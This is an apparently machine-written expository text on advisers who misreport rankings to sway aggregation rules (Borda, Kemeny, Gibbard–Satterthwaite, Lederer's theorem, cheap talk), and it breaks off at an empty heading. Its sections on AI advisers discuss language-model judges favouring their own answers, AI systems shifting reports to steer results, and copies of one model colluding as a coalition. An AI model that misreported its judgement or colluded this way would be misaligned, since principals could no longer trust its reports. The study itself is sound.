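# Advisers who misreport to influence a combined ranking

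## Advisers, aggregators and the reasons to misreport

People who face a decision often ask several others for advice and then combine what they hear. A hiring committee merges its members' rankings of the applicants, an editor weighs three referees' reports, and a search engine may blend the rankings of several algorithms. Social choice theory studies rules that turn many individual rankings into one collective result, and the economics of information studies when someone who knows more than the decision-maker will share that knowledge. Both fields have to deal with the fact that a person who understands how the reports are combined can sometimes do better by misreporting their views.

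The principal is the person whose goals the result should serve. Advisers, who may be people or AI systems, each report a ranking, an estimate or a recommendation. The aggregator is the rule or system that combines those reports into one result. An adviser manipulates the result when its report differs from its real judgement and produces a result it prefers. In practice, principals often have not fully stated what they want, which makes manipulation much harder to notice.

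### An example with four drafts

Suppose an assistant has to rank four drafts of a letter, A, B, C and D, for a manager who has asked only for "a good one". Three advisers give their rankings. Adviser 1 ranks the drafts ABCD (A best, D worst), adviser 2 ranks them BACD, and adviser 3 ranks them BADC. The assistant combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives each draft points for its position in each ranking (3, 2, 1 and 0 when there are four options) and orders the drafts by total points.

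| Draft | Points from advisers 2 and 3 | Total if adviser 1 reports ABCD | Total if adviser 1 reports ACDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With honest reports, the result is BACD. If adviser 1 moves B to the bottom and reports ACDB, the result becomes ABCD, which is adviser 1's true ranking. The three reports alone don't reveal the lie, because a careful reader might sincerely hold the ranking ACDB.

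One way to measure what adviser 1 gained is the Kemeny distance, the number of pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite order. The honest result, BACD, is at distance 1 from adviser 1's true ranking (only A and B are reversed), and the manipulated result is at distance 0. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) assumes that an adviser always prefers the result at the smaller distance from its true ranking. This assumption is convenient but not always realistic, because an adviser who cares only about which draft goes out will look only at first place.

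Four other rules come up often. Plurality counts only first places. Instant runoff selects an option that more than half of the advisers put first; if there is none, it removes the option with the fewest first places and counts again. Majority comparison takes the options two at a time and ranks one above the other if more advisers rank them in that order than in the reverse. These pairwise results can form a cycle, in which case they yield no ranking. The Kemeny rule returns the ranking with the smallest total Kemeny distance to the advisers' rankings.

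All four rules put B first here, and adviser 1's lie fails under each of them, because advisers 2 and 3 both rank B first and outnumber adviser 1. Under the Kemeny rule, for example, BACD still wins after the lie, with a total distance of 4 against 5 for ABCD. Lies can succeed under these rules with other sets of rankings, and impossibility theorems show that under mild conditions some lies can succeed under any rule. Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the points system in the eighteenth century, knew of its weakness. He told critics that he meant the scheme "only for honest men", according to Shah's *CSC304 Lecture 15*, a set of university slides on voting.

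### Working without a stated objective

If the manager had asked for the shortest draft that answers all of a client's questions, the assistant could check B against that request and see that B doesn't belong in last place. Without such a criterion, the assistant can't tell whether adviser 1 ranked B low to deceive, by mistake, or because of a taste the manager shares.

The missing objective also leaves the choice of rule open, even when everyone is honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates, in which 3 voters rank them ABCD, 5 ACBD, 7 BDCA and 6 CBDA. Plurality elects A, whom 13 of the 21 rank last. Borda elects B, with 44 points to C's 38. Majority comparison favours C, who beats every rival one to one. An aggregator with a written goal could use the rule that serves it best. If the principal hasn't written one,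 the designer partly sets the goal by choosing the rule.

Usually the principal has said what they want, but too coarsely. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) models this with a designer who instructs several copies of an AI model and merges their outputs. An output is a list of $M$ numbers, $x_1$ to $x_M$, one for each characteristic that matters. The designer can reward only $N$ coarser features, each of the form $F_j(x) = f_j(\sum_i \alpha_{ji} x_i)$, where the weight $\alpha_{ji}$ sets how much characteristic $i$ counts toward feature $j$. Two outputs with equal features therefore earn equal reward, however different they are for the person using them. In the paper's test case, the output is a list of academic references, and the designer wants a particular balance of narrow topics but can ask only for broad ones.

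That leaves the aggregator with two substitutes for a goal, and the first is agreement among the advisers. The classical case for relying on it is the Condorcet jury theorem. If each adviser is right more often than not on a two-way question, and their opinions are statistically independent, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows. Independence carries most of the weight in that argument, and AI advisers often lack it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that a panel of $k$ advisers is worth is roughly

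$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}},$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is that average correlation, so nine models were worth about 2.18 votes. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time; independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel dates from the GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generation, and newer models may make fewer errors, but fewer errors need not mean more independent ones.

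Agreement is also weakest as evidence where the objective is vague. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five model judges with three human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. On linguistic acceptability, a subjective criterion, the models correlated with one another about as well as the humans did (0.356 against 0.357), but the correlation between models and humans was only 0.207. It rose to 0.418, or 88% of the human–human level, on task quality, which listed constraints that a rater could verify. The models therefore agreed with people best on the criterion where an aggregator could have checked the answers directly.

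The second substitute is the principal's later reaction, which here is whether the manager sends the top draft, rewrites it or throws it away. Reactions are evidence of what the principal wants, but they arrive late and mostly concern the top option. If adviser 1's lie puts A first and the manager sends A without complaint, the assistant learns that A was acceptable but not whether B was better. Reactions can also become reports. When developers train a model on people's comparisons of its answers, those people are in effect advisers on what the model should do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work showing that such training can act as a hidden Borda count when the raters judge by considerations the learner cannot observe. Raters who understand this have the same reason adviser 1 had to bury a rival option.

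### Different wants and different knowledge

Adviser 1 may have wanted A to win because adviser 1 wrote it, or because adviser 1 knew that B includes a price the client rejected in a phone call that morning, which the manager never heard about. The false report and its effect on the totals are the same in both cases, but the lie harms the manager in the first case and helps the manager in the second.

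Advisers may want different results, or they may know things that the principal does not. These are separate problems, and advice can suffer from either or both. The Stanford Encyclopedia draws a similar distinction between two ways of judging a voting method. On the procedural view, a method is good if it treats everyone's opinions in the right way, which suits a group settling what it wants. On the epistemic view, there is a correct answer independent of the vote, the ballots express beliefs about it, and a good method finds it. Advice to a principal is mostly epistemic in aim, since some ranking would serve the principal best. But advisers also have their own wants, and a ballot doesn't record whether beliefs or wants produced it.

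Most real panels include some people who are trying to find out which option is best and others who have settled preferences because of how the decision affects them personally. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) gives hiring and corporate strategy as examples. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each adviser is both informed and biased. A doctor consults several medical AI models because they have information the doctor lacks, but each model also leans towards the drugs of the company that built or sponsored it.

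The right remedy depends on whether advisers share the principal's goal. If they do, and differ only in what they have seen, the task is to pool their evidence, and more advisers with independent information should help. If they want different things, their extra information may never reach the principal. Economists use models of cheap talk (advice that is free to give and that no one can check before the decision) to study how much information gets through. Even a shared goal doesn't guarantee honest reports. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (2026), a study of expert panels, cites a 1996 result by David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks that sincere voting can be irrational even when everyone wants the best option chosen. A vote matters only when it tips the result, so an adviser may consider what the others must have seen for the vote to be that close and conclude that their evidence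 outweighs the adviser's own.

A bare ranking makes all of this worse. Adviser 1 knew that the price in B was wrong but had nowhere to write that, and could act on that knowledge only by ranking B lower than an honest comparison of the drafts would justify.

### Error, favouritism and manipulation

A bad report can be an honest error, as when an adviser misreads a draft and ranks it last. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) illustrates this with a football referee who relies on a linesman to decide whether a player is offside. A referee who passes on a mistaken offside call in good faith is honest, because an honest report is one that matches what the person reporting believes, even if that belief is false.

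Sincere favouritism is harder to classify. The adviser reports its real judgement, but something irrelevant to the principal has biased that judgement, such as a referee's fondness for work in their own style. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight language models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then rank all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written which. For each answer, they took the average rank given by the other seven models and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it, which holds the answer's quality fixed. Every model favoured its own work, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. Revealing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect. The set-up didn't reward models for placing well, so favouritism seems a better explanation than strategy, though rankings alone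 can't prove what a model really judged.

A weak judge may endorse its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, rather than because it favours itself, and would have endorsed a similar wrong answer from anyone. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures how much more often a judge prefers its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior one from a model of comparable ability. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews findings that judges also favour models from their own family.

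A manipulator, unlike an honest but mistaken adviser or a sincerely partial one, reports a ranking that departs from its judgement because of the effect on the result. Of the three, only the manipulator has a reason to change its ranking when the aggregator changes the rule, so a change of ranking can serve as a test. Adviser 1 gains from reporting ACDB under Borda but not under the Kemeny rule, so a switch to ABCD when the rule changes would be evidence of manipulation. The test can miss manipulators, such as one who reports ACDB out of habit under every rule, but it does not require access to the adviser's private judgement.

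The remedies differ too. More advisers, or better ones, can reduce the effect of honest errors if those errors are independent. Addressing favouritism means keeping advisers away from options in which they have a stake, or correcting for a bias of known size. Neither measure works against an adviser who adapts to the correction, so the literature on manipulation concentrates on the rule for combining rankings.

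### Strategy-proofness and truthful equilibrium

A rule is strategy-proof if no adviser can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In Lederer's notation, let $\succ_i$ be adviser $i$'s true ranking, $f(R)$ the result when $i$ reports it, and $f(R')$ the result when $i$ alone reports something else. Strategy-proofness requires

$$\Delta(\succ_i, f(R)) \leq \Delta(\succ_i, f(R'))$$

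for every adviser and every possible set of reports, where $\Delta$ is the Kemeny distance. A majority vote between two drafts passes, since a false vote can only help the draft the adviser likes less. A rule that copies adviser 2's ranking and ignores everyone else also passes, which shows that strategy-proofness alone doesn't make a rule any good.

A truthful equilibrium is a weaker condition, in which honesty is each adviser's best reply provided that the others are honest. For example, the assistant might pay each adviser a small sum for naming the same best draft as a randomly chosen colleague. If the colleagues are honest, and an adviser's own opinion is the best available guide to theirs, the adviser earns the most by being honest. But if the colleagues have all agreed to name whichever draft is on top of the pile, an honest adviser earns less than one who joins them. Honest reporting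 and naming the top draft are therefore both equilibria of this scheme.

An adviser's incentive to lie depends on what it knows about the other advisers. Adviser 1's lie worked because advisers 2 and 3 held BACD and BADC. Had they held ACBD and ABCD, an honest report would have produced ABCD, adviser 1's ideal result, and the lie would have produced ACBD. An adviser who can't tell which case it is in may do better on average by reporting honestly, so honesty can be an equilibrium even under a rule that is not strategy-proof. This protection lasts only as long as the uncertainty, and an adviser that meets the same colleagues thousands of times will probably learn what they tend to report.

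### AI systems as advisers

Trained AI systems already act as advisers in several common designs. The oldest is the ensemble, in which a program merges the outputs of several models. Lederer lists ensembles among the uses of rank aggregation and suggests strategy-proofness as a defence against individual algorithms that behave maliciously. Panels of model judges are a more literal case. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) has language models rank one another's answers and combines the rankings by Borda, Kemeny and other rules, of which Kemeny matched human rankings best. The judges in such a panel are also the contestants, which would count as a conflict of interest on a human committee.

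In a third design, agents report to a coordinating model. *Agents that Matter* (2026) describes a lead agent that cannot search documents or act in the environment. It reads the worker agents' findings, decides when there is enough evidence and writes the final answer, so nearly all its information about the current task comes from these advisers. Other systems deliberately give agents different objectives. *Multi-Agent Video Recommenders* (2026) describes a short-video platform where the main agent maximises watch time, while auxiliary agents each maximise their own signal, such as likes, follows or comments, and pass information to the main agent.

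The definition of manipulation requires some account of an AI system's "real judgement", but it doesn't require the system to have intentions in the human sense. A workable stand-in for that judgement is the ranking the system gives when its report has no effect on the result. If its reports shift away from that ranking once they count, and the shift moves the result towards whatever its training rewarded, the principal is as badly served as by a colleague who did the same deliberately.

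## Proofs that ranking rules can be manipulated

Adviser 1's lie about the drafts worked under Borda and failed under the four other rules, but no acceptable rule is safe from every such lie. Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured this in 1961, and the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved it in the 1970s.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

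The theorem concerns rules that take a complete ranking from every adviser and return one winner. If there are at least three options, every option can win, and no adviser is a dictator, then for at least one set of true rankings, some adviser can get a winner it prefers by misreporting. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) uses the standard term "onto" for a rule under which every option wins for some set of reports. Equivalently, with three or more options, a rule that is onto and strategy-proof (no adviser can ever gain by misreporting) must be a dictatorship.

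Each condition excludes some rule that can't be manipulated. A majority vote between two options is strategy-proof, so with four drafts, the assistant could prevent manipulation by ignoring C and D and holding a majority vote between A and B. But C would then lose even if all three advisers put it first. (Ignoring only D would leave three possible winners, so the theorem would still apply.) A dictator, meaning an adviser whose first choice always wins, has no reason to lie, and the other advisers can't affect the result. The rule must also name exactly one winner, so it has to break ties somehow.

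The theorem also assumes that advisers may hold any ranking and that the rule does not use chance. Relaxing either assumption allows some rules that advisers cannot manipulate, which a later section covers. But if a random rule must also be efficient, Gibbard's 1977 result leaves few options other than choosing a dictator at random.

### Why one adviser ends up in control

*A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Ninjbat, 2018) starts from a strategy-proof rule and identifies its dictator. Each step of the proof changes one adviser's ranking and determines whether the winner can change as a result. If the winner does change, the adviser cannot prefer the new winner according to its old ranking, or the old winner according to its new ranking. In either case, it could get a winner it prefers by reporting the other ranking instead of its true one, which a strategy-proof rule does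 not allow.

The proof relies on unanimity, meaning that an option wins if everyone ranks it first. Unanimity follows from the "every option can win" condition. Suppose A wins under some set of reports, and the advisers then move A to the top one at a time. A keeps winning after each move, because an adviser whose move made A lose would want to undo it.

If every adviser ranks either A or B first, then A or B must win. In the simplest case, A's supporters rank B second and B's supporters rank A second. Suppose that C wins, and let A's supporters swap A and B one at a time. Each of them prefers both A and B to every other option, so an adviser whose swap made A or B win would gain by lying. The winner therefore stays outside the pair even once everyone ranks B first, which contradicts unanimity. Ninjbat extends the argument to supporters with other second choices.

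A group of advisers is decisive if any option that all of them rank first wins, whatever the other advisers report. If a rule can't be manipulated, one extreme case is enough to establish this for an option A. In that case, A wins when everyone in the group ranks it first and everyone outside ranks it last. If an outsider could then make A lose by changing their report, an outsider who truly ranks A last would gain by misreporting. If A lost because a member reordered the options below it, a member who truly held the new order would gain by reporting the old one. Neither can happen under a rule that can't be manipulated, so A wins whenever the whole group ranks it first.

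The group's power over A extends to any other option, such as B. Suppose the members rank A first and B second, while the outsiders rank C first and B last, so that A wins. The members then swap A and B one at a time. The winner must remain A or B throughout, because if a swap made another option win, the member who made it would do better by swapping back. Once all the members have swapped, everyone ranks either B or C first, so the winner must also be B or C. B therefore wins when every member ranks it first and every outsider ranks it last, which is the same extreme case as for A.

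The last step shows that any decisive group of two or more advisers contains a smaller decisive group. Suppose one member, adviser 1, ranks A first and B last, the other members rank B first and A last, and the outsiders rank A first and B last. A or B must win. If B wins, it wins even though only the other members rank it first and everyone else ranks it last, so those members are decisive without adviser 1. If A wins, Ninjbat has everyone except adviser 1 move C to the top and A to the bottom, in an order chosen so that any switch away from A would let some adviser gain by misreporting. A therefore still wins when adviser 1 ranks it first and everyone else ranks it last, so adviser 1 alone is decisive.

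A group of advisers is decisive if the combined ranking places one option above another whenever everyone in the group does. Unanimity makes the whole panel decisive. This group can be narrowed repeatedly to smaller decisive groups until only one adviser remains, the dictator. The argument requires a third option, which is why majority voting between two options is safe from manipulation.

### What the theorem leaves open

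A rule counts as manipulable if an adviser can gain by lying in just one set of rankings, and ten advisers ranking five options can submit about $6 \times 10^{20}$ different sets. The theorem therefore doesn't show how often lying benefits an adviser, or by how much. It also doesn't show whether the principal loses anything, since adviser 1's lie about B would have helped a manager who didn't know that the price was wrong.

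Such a proof also leaves open whether an adviser could find a lie that works. The adviser would need a good idea of what the others will report, and would then have to do a calculation that is very hard in the worst case for some rules. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) is part of the literature on this difficulty, which a later section covers along with simulations.

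### Does returning a whole ranking help?

The assistant had to rank the drafts, which leaves more room for compromise than choosing a single winner. An adviser whose choice for first place is rejected might still get the order it wants among the lower places.

The theorem applies directly to advisers who care only about first place, because the top of the combined ranking is a winner. For other advisers, we can't say whether a rule can be manipulated until we specify which combined rankings they prefer. For example, an adviser whose true ranking is ABC might prefer BAC to CAB, because BAC reverses one pair and CAB reverses two. But an adviser with the same true ranking who cares most that A beats B would prefer CAB.

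Almost no rule is strategy-proof if we assume only that each adviser likes its own ranking best. When a truthful report produces a ranking other than the adviser's own, and a different report would change the result, the adviser might prefer the changed result. To exclude every such case, the rule must either return exactly the ranking an adviser reports or ignore that adviser's report, for any given reports from the others. Only dictatorships and rules with a fixed result do this.

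Lederer therefore uses the Kemeny-distance assumption from the previous section, under which an adviser prefers the result that reverses fewer pairs in its true ranking. The argument for it is that many applications already combine rankings by minimising total Kemeny distance, which makes sense only if closer results are better for the people who submitted them. The assumption is a reasonable default for an adviser with opinions about all the options.

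Under this assumption the Kemeny rule, which resisted adviser 1, turns out to be manipulable too. Lederer's example has five advisers and four options.

| Adviser | Report | Distance to DABC | Distance to CDAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABCD | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | CDAB | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | DBAC | 1 | 4 |
| 4, honest | BCDA | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | ADCB | 2 | 3 |
| **Total with honest reports** | | **13** | **14** |
| 4, lying | CBDA | 5 | 2 |
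| **Total after the lie** | | **14** | **13** |

With honest reports, the result is DABC, at distance 4 from adviser 4's true ranking, BCDA. If adviser 4 swaps B and C and reports CBDA, the result becomes CDAB, at distance 3. Adviser 4 loses B above C but gains C above both D and A.

However, the lie helps adviser 4 only if the tie-break picks CDAB. After the lie, ACDB and DACB tie with CDAB at a total distance of 13, and both are at distance 5 from adviser 4's true ranking, so adviser 4 loses if either is picked. A different tie-break would make this lie fail, but the rule could still be manipulated.

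### An impossibility theorem for rankings

Lederer's main theorem, which Lederer first published with Manuel Eberl at a conference on multi-agent systems in May 2026, covers far more than the Kemeny rule, and it holds for every way of breaking ties. It concerns rules with two properties. A rule is anonymous if it ignores who submitted which ranking. It is unanimous if it places one option above another whenever every adviser does. Nearly every rule in common use has both. The theorem is that no anonymous and unanimous rule is strategy-proof when there are

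- five or more options and an even number of advisers, or
- four options and a number of advisers divisible by four.

Whether strategy-proofness fails with four or more options also depends on the number of advisers, which matters for small panels. With four options and three or five advisers, a computer search found rules that are anonymous, unanimous and strategy-proof. The manager's case, with three advisers and four drafts, is one of these exceptions. For five or more options and an odd number of advisers, Lederer proves an impossibility only under a stronger condition, that the rule must rank one option above another whenever all advisers but one do. This condition is demanding for a panel of three, where the rule must follow any two advisers who agree, but all the common rules satisfy it when advisers greatly outnumber options.

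A ranking rule is majority-consistent if it returns the majority ranking whenever the pairwise majorities form one. With four options and three or more advisers, no majority-consistent rule is strategy-proof. An assistant who wanted a strategy-proof rule for the four drafts would therefore have to accept one that sometimes overrides a clear majority ranking.

Lederer proves a version of this second theorem by hand, for nine advisers. The proof uses two sets of reports in which the pairwise majorities form a cycle, so majority consistency doesn't determine the result. Changing one adviser's ranking can remove the cycle, and majority consistency then determines the result. Each such change limits what the original result can be if the rule can't be manipulated. For example, if adviser 1 could get a result at distance 4 from its true ranking by misreporting, reporting honestly must give a result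 at distance 4 or less. Five limits of this kind exclude every ranking but ADCB for the first set of reports, and five more exclude every ranking but DCBA for the second. The two sets differ only in adviser 3's report, which is DBAC in the first and DBCA in the second. If adviser 3's true ranking is DBAC, reporting DBCA instead reduces the result's distance from that ranking from 3 to 2.

The main theorem fails if any of its conditions is dropped. A rule that always returns the same ranking is anonymous and strategy-proof but not unanimous, while a dictatorship is unanimous and strategy-proof but not anonymous. Athanasoglou and colleagues have also constructed strategy-proof, unanimous rules that are neither anonymous nor dictatorial, so this theorem, unlike Gibbard and Satterthwaite's, would not hold if anonymity were weakened to non-dictatorship. An aggregator willing to treat its advisers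 unequally therefore has more rules to choose from.

### How a computer proved it

With five options and two advisers there are $(5!)^2 = 14{,}400$ possible sets of reports, and a rule must assign one of 120 rankings to each. There are far too many such rules to try one by one, but a single logical formula can describe them all. Each variable in Lederer's formula stands for a statement of the form "for these reports, the result is this ranking". Some clauses ensure that every set of reports gets exactly one result. Others forbid any pair of results that would let an adviser gain by lying, such as DABC for the honest reports in the Kemeny example and CDAB after adviser 4's switch. The formula enforces anonymity by treating reports as an unordered collection, and unanimity by leaving out the variables for results that would violate it.

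The formula has 227,880 variables and 59,445,060 clauses. A SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a formula, showed in less than a minute that none satisfies this one. It did the same for four options and four advisers.

Two short arguments extend these base cases to larger ones. If a suitable rule existed for six options, it could be turned into one for five by adding a dummy option at the bottom of every ranking, applying the rule and deleting the dummy from the result. Unanimity keeps the dummy at the bottom, so it doesn't affect distances or give advisers new ways to misreport. Similarly, a rule for four advisers could be turned into one for two by counting each report twice. Since no suitable rule exists for the small cases, none exists for the larger ones. The doubling argument also explains the theorem's strange-looking conditions,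 because copying two advisers produces only panels with an even number of members, and copying four produces only panels whose size is a multiple of four.

A computer's finding that no suitable rule exists is harder to check than a finding that one does, because there is no rule to inspect. Lederer extracted a readable proof for five options and two advisers, but it runs to more than 20 pages and applies strategy-proofness over 3,000 times. The case of four options and four advisers involves thousands of sets of reports and has no readable proof. Eberl and Lederer therefore verified the whole theorem in Isabelle, a program that checks each logical step of a proof, and released the verification in January 2026. Readers now need to check only that the definitions given to Isabelle match the intended concepts.

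### Where the Kemeny rule is safe

With up to three options, the Kemeny rule is strategy-proof, given a suitable tie-break. For any number of options, it meets a weaker condition called betweenness strategy-proofness, which Bossert and Sprumont introduced in 2014. A ranking lies between two others if it orders every pair of options on which they agree the same way they do. Under this condition, an adviser cannot lie to get a different result that lies between their true ranking and the result of reporting honestly. Such a result would be better for the adviser by almost any standard, because it would remove some disagreements with their true ranking without adding any.

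The reason the Kemeny rule passes is fairly simple. Let $t$ be the adviser's true ranking, $r$ the honest result and $r'$ a ranking between them, so that

$$\Delta(t, r) = \Delta(t, r') + \Delta(r', r).$$

An honest report therefore favours $r'$ over $r$ by $\Delta(r', r)$. No report can favour it by more, because no ranking can be closer to $r'$ than to $r$ by more than the distance between them. If $r$ wins when the adviser reports honestly, it still beats $r'$ under any other report, either outright or by the same tie-break.

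Adviser 4's lie doesn't contradict this, because CDAB isn't between BCDA and DABC. Both of those rankings place B above C, while CDAB places C above B. Under the Kemeny rule, an adviser can gain only by giving up some pairs on which the honest result matched their true ranking in order to get others to match. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the Kemeny assumption that every pair matters equally. An adviser who cared more about B against C than about the other pairs would have reported honestly.

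### How much a lie can gain

If every practical rule is manipulable, it would help to know which ones offer the smallest rewards. Finding a profitable lie takes effort and information, so a small enough reward might not be worth pursuing. Lederer measures the reward with the incentive ratio. Let the adviser's utility $u$ be the number of pairs on which the result agrees with its true ranking, out of $m(m-1)/2$ pairs for $m$ options. The incentive ratio is the largest possible value of

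$$\frac{u(\text{result after the lie})}{u(\text{honest result})}$$

over all sets of reports, all numbers of advisers and all lies. A strategy-proof rule has a ratio of 1. Adviser 4's lie raised its utility from 2 to 3, a ratio of 1.5, and adviser 1's original lie under Borda raised its utility from 5 to 6, a ratio of 1.2. The worst cases are much larger.

| Rule | Incentive ratio | With 4 options | With 10 options |
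|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, plurality and other positional scoring rules | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded |
| Kemeny | between $m(m-1)/2 - m$ and $m(m-1)/2$ | 2 to 6 | 35 to 45 |
| Other distance scoring rules | $m(m-1)/2$ | 6 | 45 |
| Minimal Compromise | $m-2$ | 2 | 8 |

Positional scoring rules give points by position. Distance scoring rules generalise the Kemeny rule. They apply a penalty to each adviser's distance from the combined ranking, such as the square of that distance, and choose the ranking with the smallest total penalty.

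"Unbounded" means only that an adviser who agrees with the honest result on no pair can gain something by lying, since any gain from zero counts as infinite. Suppose 24 advisers submit the 24 possible rankings of four drafts, one each. Under Borda every draft gets 36 points, and an alphabetical tie-break returns ABCD. The adviser whose true ranking is DCBA agrees with this result on no pair, but can change it to BCAD by reporting CBDA. BCAD matches the adviser's true ranking on two of the six pairs. Such gains never exceed $m-2$ pairs under plurality but can reach roughly $m^2/4$ under Borda.

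The same adviser could not change the result by lying under the Kemeny rule, because its honest report already opposes the result on every pair and any other report would oppose it less. But the Kemeny rule's figure in the table is still alarming, because it means that an adviser who agrees with the honest result on only one pair can sometimes obtain nearly its ideal ranking by lying.

The Minimal Compromise rule orders options by the worst position any adviser gives them. No unanimous rule that ranks options by scores based on how often each appears in each position has a lower ratio. The rule limits an adviser's proportional gain, but not necessarily the harm to the principal. One adviser can push any option into the bottom group by ranking it last, however many others rank it first. Among the manager's drafts, A and B never rank below second, while C ranks last once and D twice. C and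 D therefore tie, and breaking ties alphabetically gives ABCD. If adviser 2 reports BCDA, A drops into a tie with C and D, and the result is BACD, adviser 2's true ranking.

Limits on the gain from lying can be tighter when a few advisers rank many options, as panels of AI judges often do. Lederer points to Proportional Sequential Borda, a rule that guarantees each of $n$ honest advisers ranking $m$ options agreement on at least $m(m-1)/2n$ pairs, rounded down. Three advisers ranking 20 drafts would each agree with the combined ranking on at least 63 of the 190 pairs. Lying could at best raise that to 190, so the ratio can't exceed about 3, compared with a general limit of 18 for Minimal Compromise.

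### Tied winners

John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz showed that Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result mostly still holds when a rule can return several tied winners. As with rankings, their result depends on how advisers compare outcomes. An optimist judges a set of winners by the best option in it, and a pessimist by the worst. The Duggan–Schwartz theorem covers anonymous rules with at least three options, each of which can win. Under any such rule, either some optimist or pessimist can gain by lying, or the winners always include every adviser's first choice.

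The exception is valid but has little practical use. If the assistant returns every draft that anyone ranked first, an optimist is always satisfied and a pessimist can't remove a draft that someone else ranked first. But a manager whose three advisers favour three different drafts would get all three back and still have to choose.

### Coalitions

Under a strategy-proof rule, no single adviser can gain by misreporting, but a coalition still might. A coalition manipulates the result when several advisers misreport together and each of them prefers the new result to the one their honest reports would have produced.

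Under the Kemeny rule with three options, for example, two advisers can gain by misreporting together. Suppose adviser 1's true ranking is BCA, adviser 2's is CAB and adviser 3's is ABC. Those three rankings tie at a total distance of 4, and an alphabetical tie-break returns ABC, which is at distance 2 from both adviser 1's and adviser 2's true rankings. Neither can get a closer result by misreporting alone. If both report CBA, however, the rule returns CBA, which is at distance 1 from each of their true rankings and is the exact reverse of adviser 3's.

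The agreement is fragile because each adviser is tempted to break it. If adviser 1 reports CBA as promised but adviser 2 reports truthfully, the result is CAB, adviser 2's ideal ranking. Any coalition under a strategy-proof rule has this weakness, because honesty is at least as good for each member whatever the others do. The coalition therefore needs a way to hold its members to the deal. That may be difficult for independent experts, but it would be easy for several AI agents under one company's control.

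Preventing manipulation by coalitions is a stronger requirement than preventing it by individuals, and the impossibility results for coalitions came earlier. Bossert and Storcken showed in 1992 that a group version of strategy-proofness, again using Kemeny distance, conflicts with a technical independence condition.

Copies of a single adviser are a special case. Under a strategy-proof rule, several advisers who share a true ranking can't gain by all switching to the same false one. If they switch one at a time, no switch brings the result closer to their true ranking, because the rule is strategy-proof, so the whole sequence doesn't either. Lederer uses this fact in the step that doubles the number of advisers.

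Under other rules, copies of one model can together change a result that a single adviser could not. For example, suppose eleven advisers vote by plurality. Five rank the options CAB, three rank them ABC, and three are copies of one model that ranks them BAC. C wins with five first places. If one copy switches its vote to A, A still has only four. If all three switch, A wins six to five, and each copy gets its second choice instead of its last.

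## Models of biased advice

Rules such as Borda and Kemeny combine rankings without adjusting for the advisers' motives. A principal who hears advice in person can consider what the adviser wants and discount the advice accordingly. Economists analyse this situation with models of cheap talk, which is advice that is free to give and cannot be checked. In these models, the principal does whatever seems best after hearing the advice rather than following a fixed rule, and the adviser knows this.

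### One adviser and one number

The standard model comes from Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Suppose the manager has to choose a discount for a client, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the most the company allows). Some discount $\theta$, which economists call the state, would be best for the company. The manager considers every value of $\theta$ equally likely, but a salesperson knows the true one. If the manager chooses discount $a$, the two of them lose

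$$\text{manager: } (a-\theta)^2 \qquad \text{salesperson: } (a-\theta-b)^2.$$

The salesperson earns a commission on closed sales, and so wants a discount that is higher than the best one by $b$, the bias.

The salesperson can't credibly give an exact figure. If the manager believed it, the salesperson would add $b$ to the truth. If the manager subtracted $b$ to compensate, the salesperson would add $2b$, and so on without end.

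This argument holds only if the scale is fine enough. In the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, Wolitzky (2024) considers a case with only four possible states: 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. If a salesperson has a bias of 3/16 and knows that 0 is right, the salesperson's ideal is 3/16. The salesperson will therefore say 1/4, which misses the ideal by 1/16, rather than 0, which misses it by 3/16. With a bias below 1/8, even the smallest exaggeration overshoots the ideal by more than the truth falls short of it, so the salesperson tells the truth. On a continuous scale, a smaller exaggeration is always available.

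The salesperson can credibly name a range. Suppose some messages lead the manager to choose a discount $a$ and others lead to a higher one, $a'$. The salesperson prefers whichever is closer to $\theta+b$, so the choice of message switches at the single value of $\theta$ where $\theta+b$ is halfway between the two discounts. Below that value, the salesperson sends a message that produces $a$, and above it, a message that produces $a'$. The values of $\theta$ that lead to each discount therefore form an interval, and the manager learns only which interval contains $\theta$.

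The number of intervals is also limited. The lower discount, $a$, is an average of states below the switch point, so it can't be above that point. The midpoint between the two discounts is $b$ above the switch point, so $a'$ must exceed $a$ by at least $2b$, and only a limited number of discounts that far apart can fit between 0 and 1. Sobel and Crawford proved that equilibria of this kind exist for a much wider class of preferences. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in that proof and repaired it, so the theorem still holds.

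### Why each interval is longer than the last

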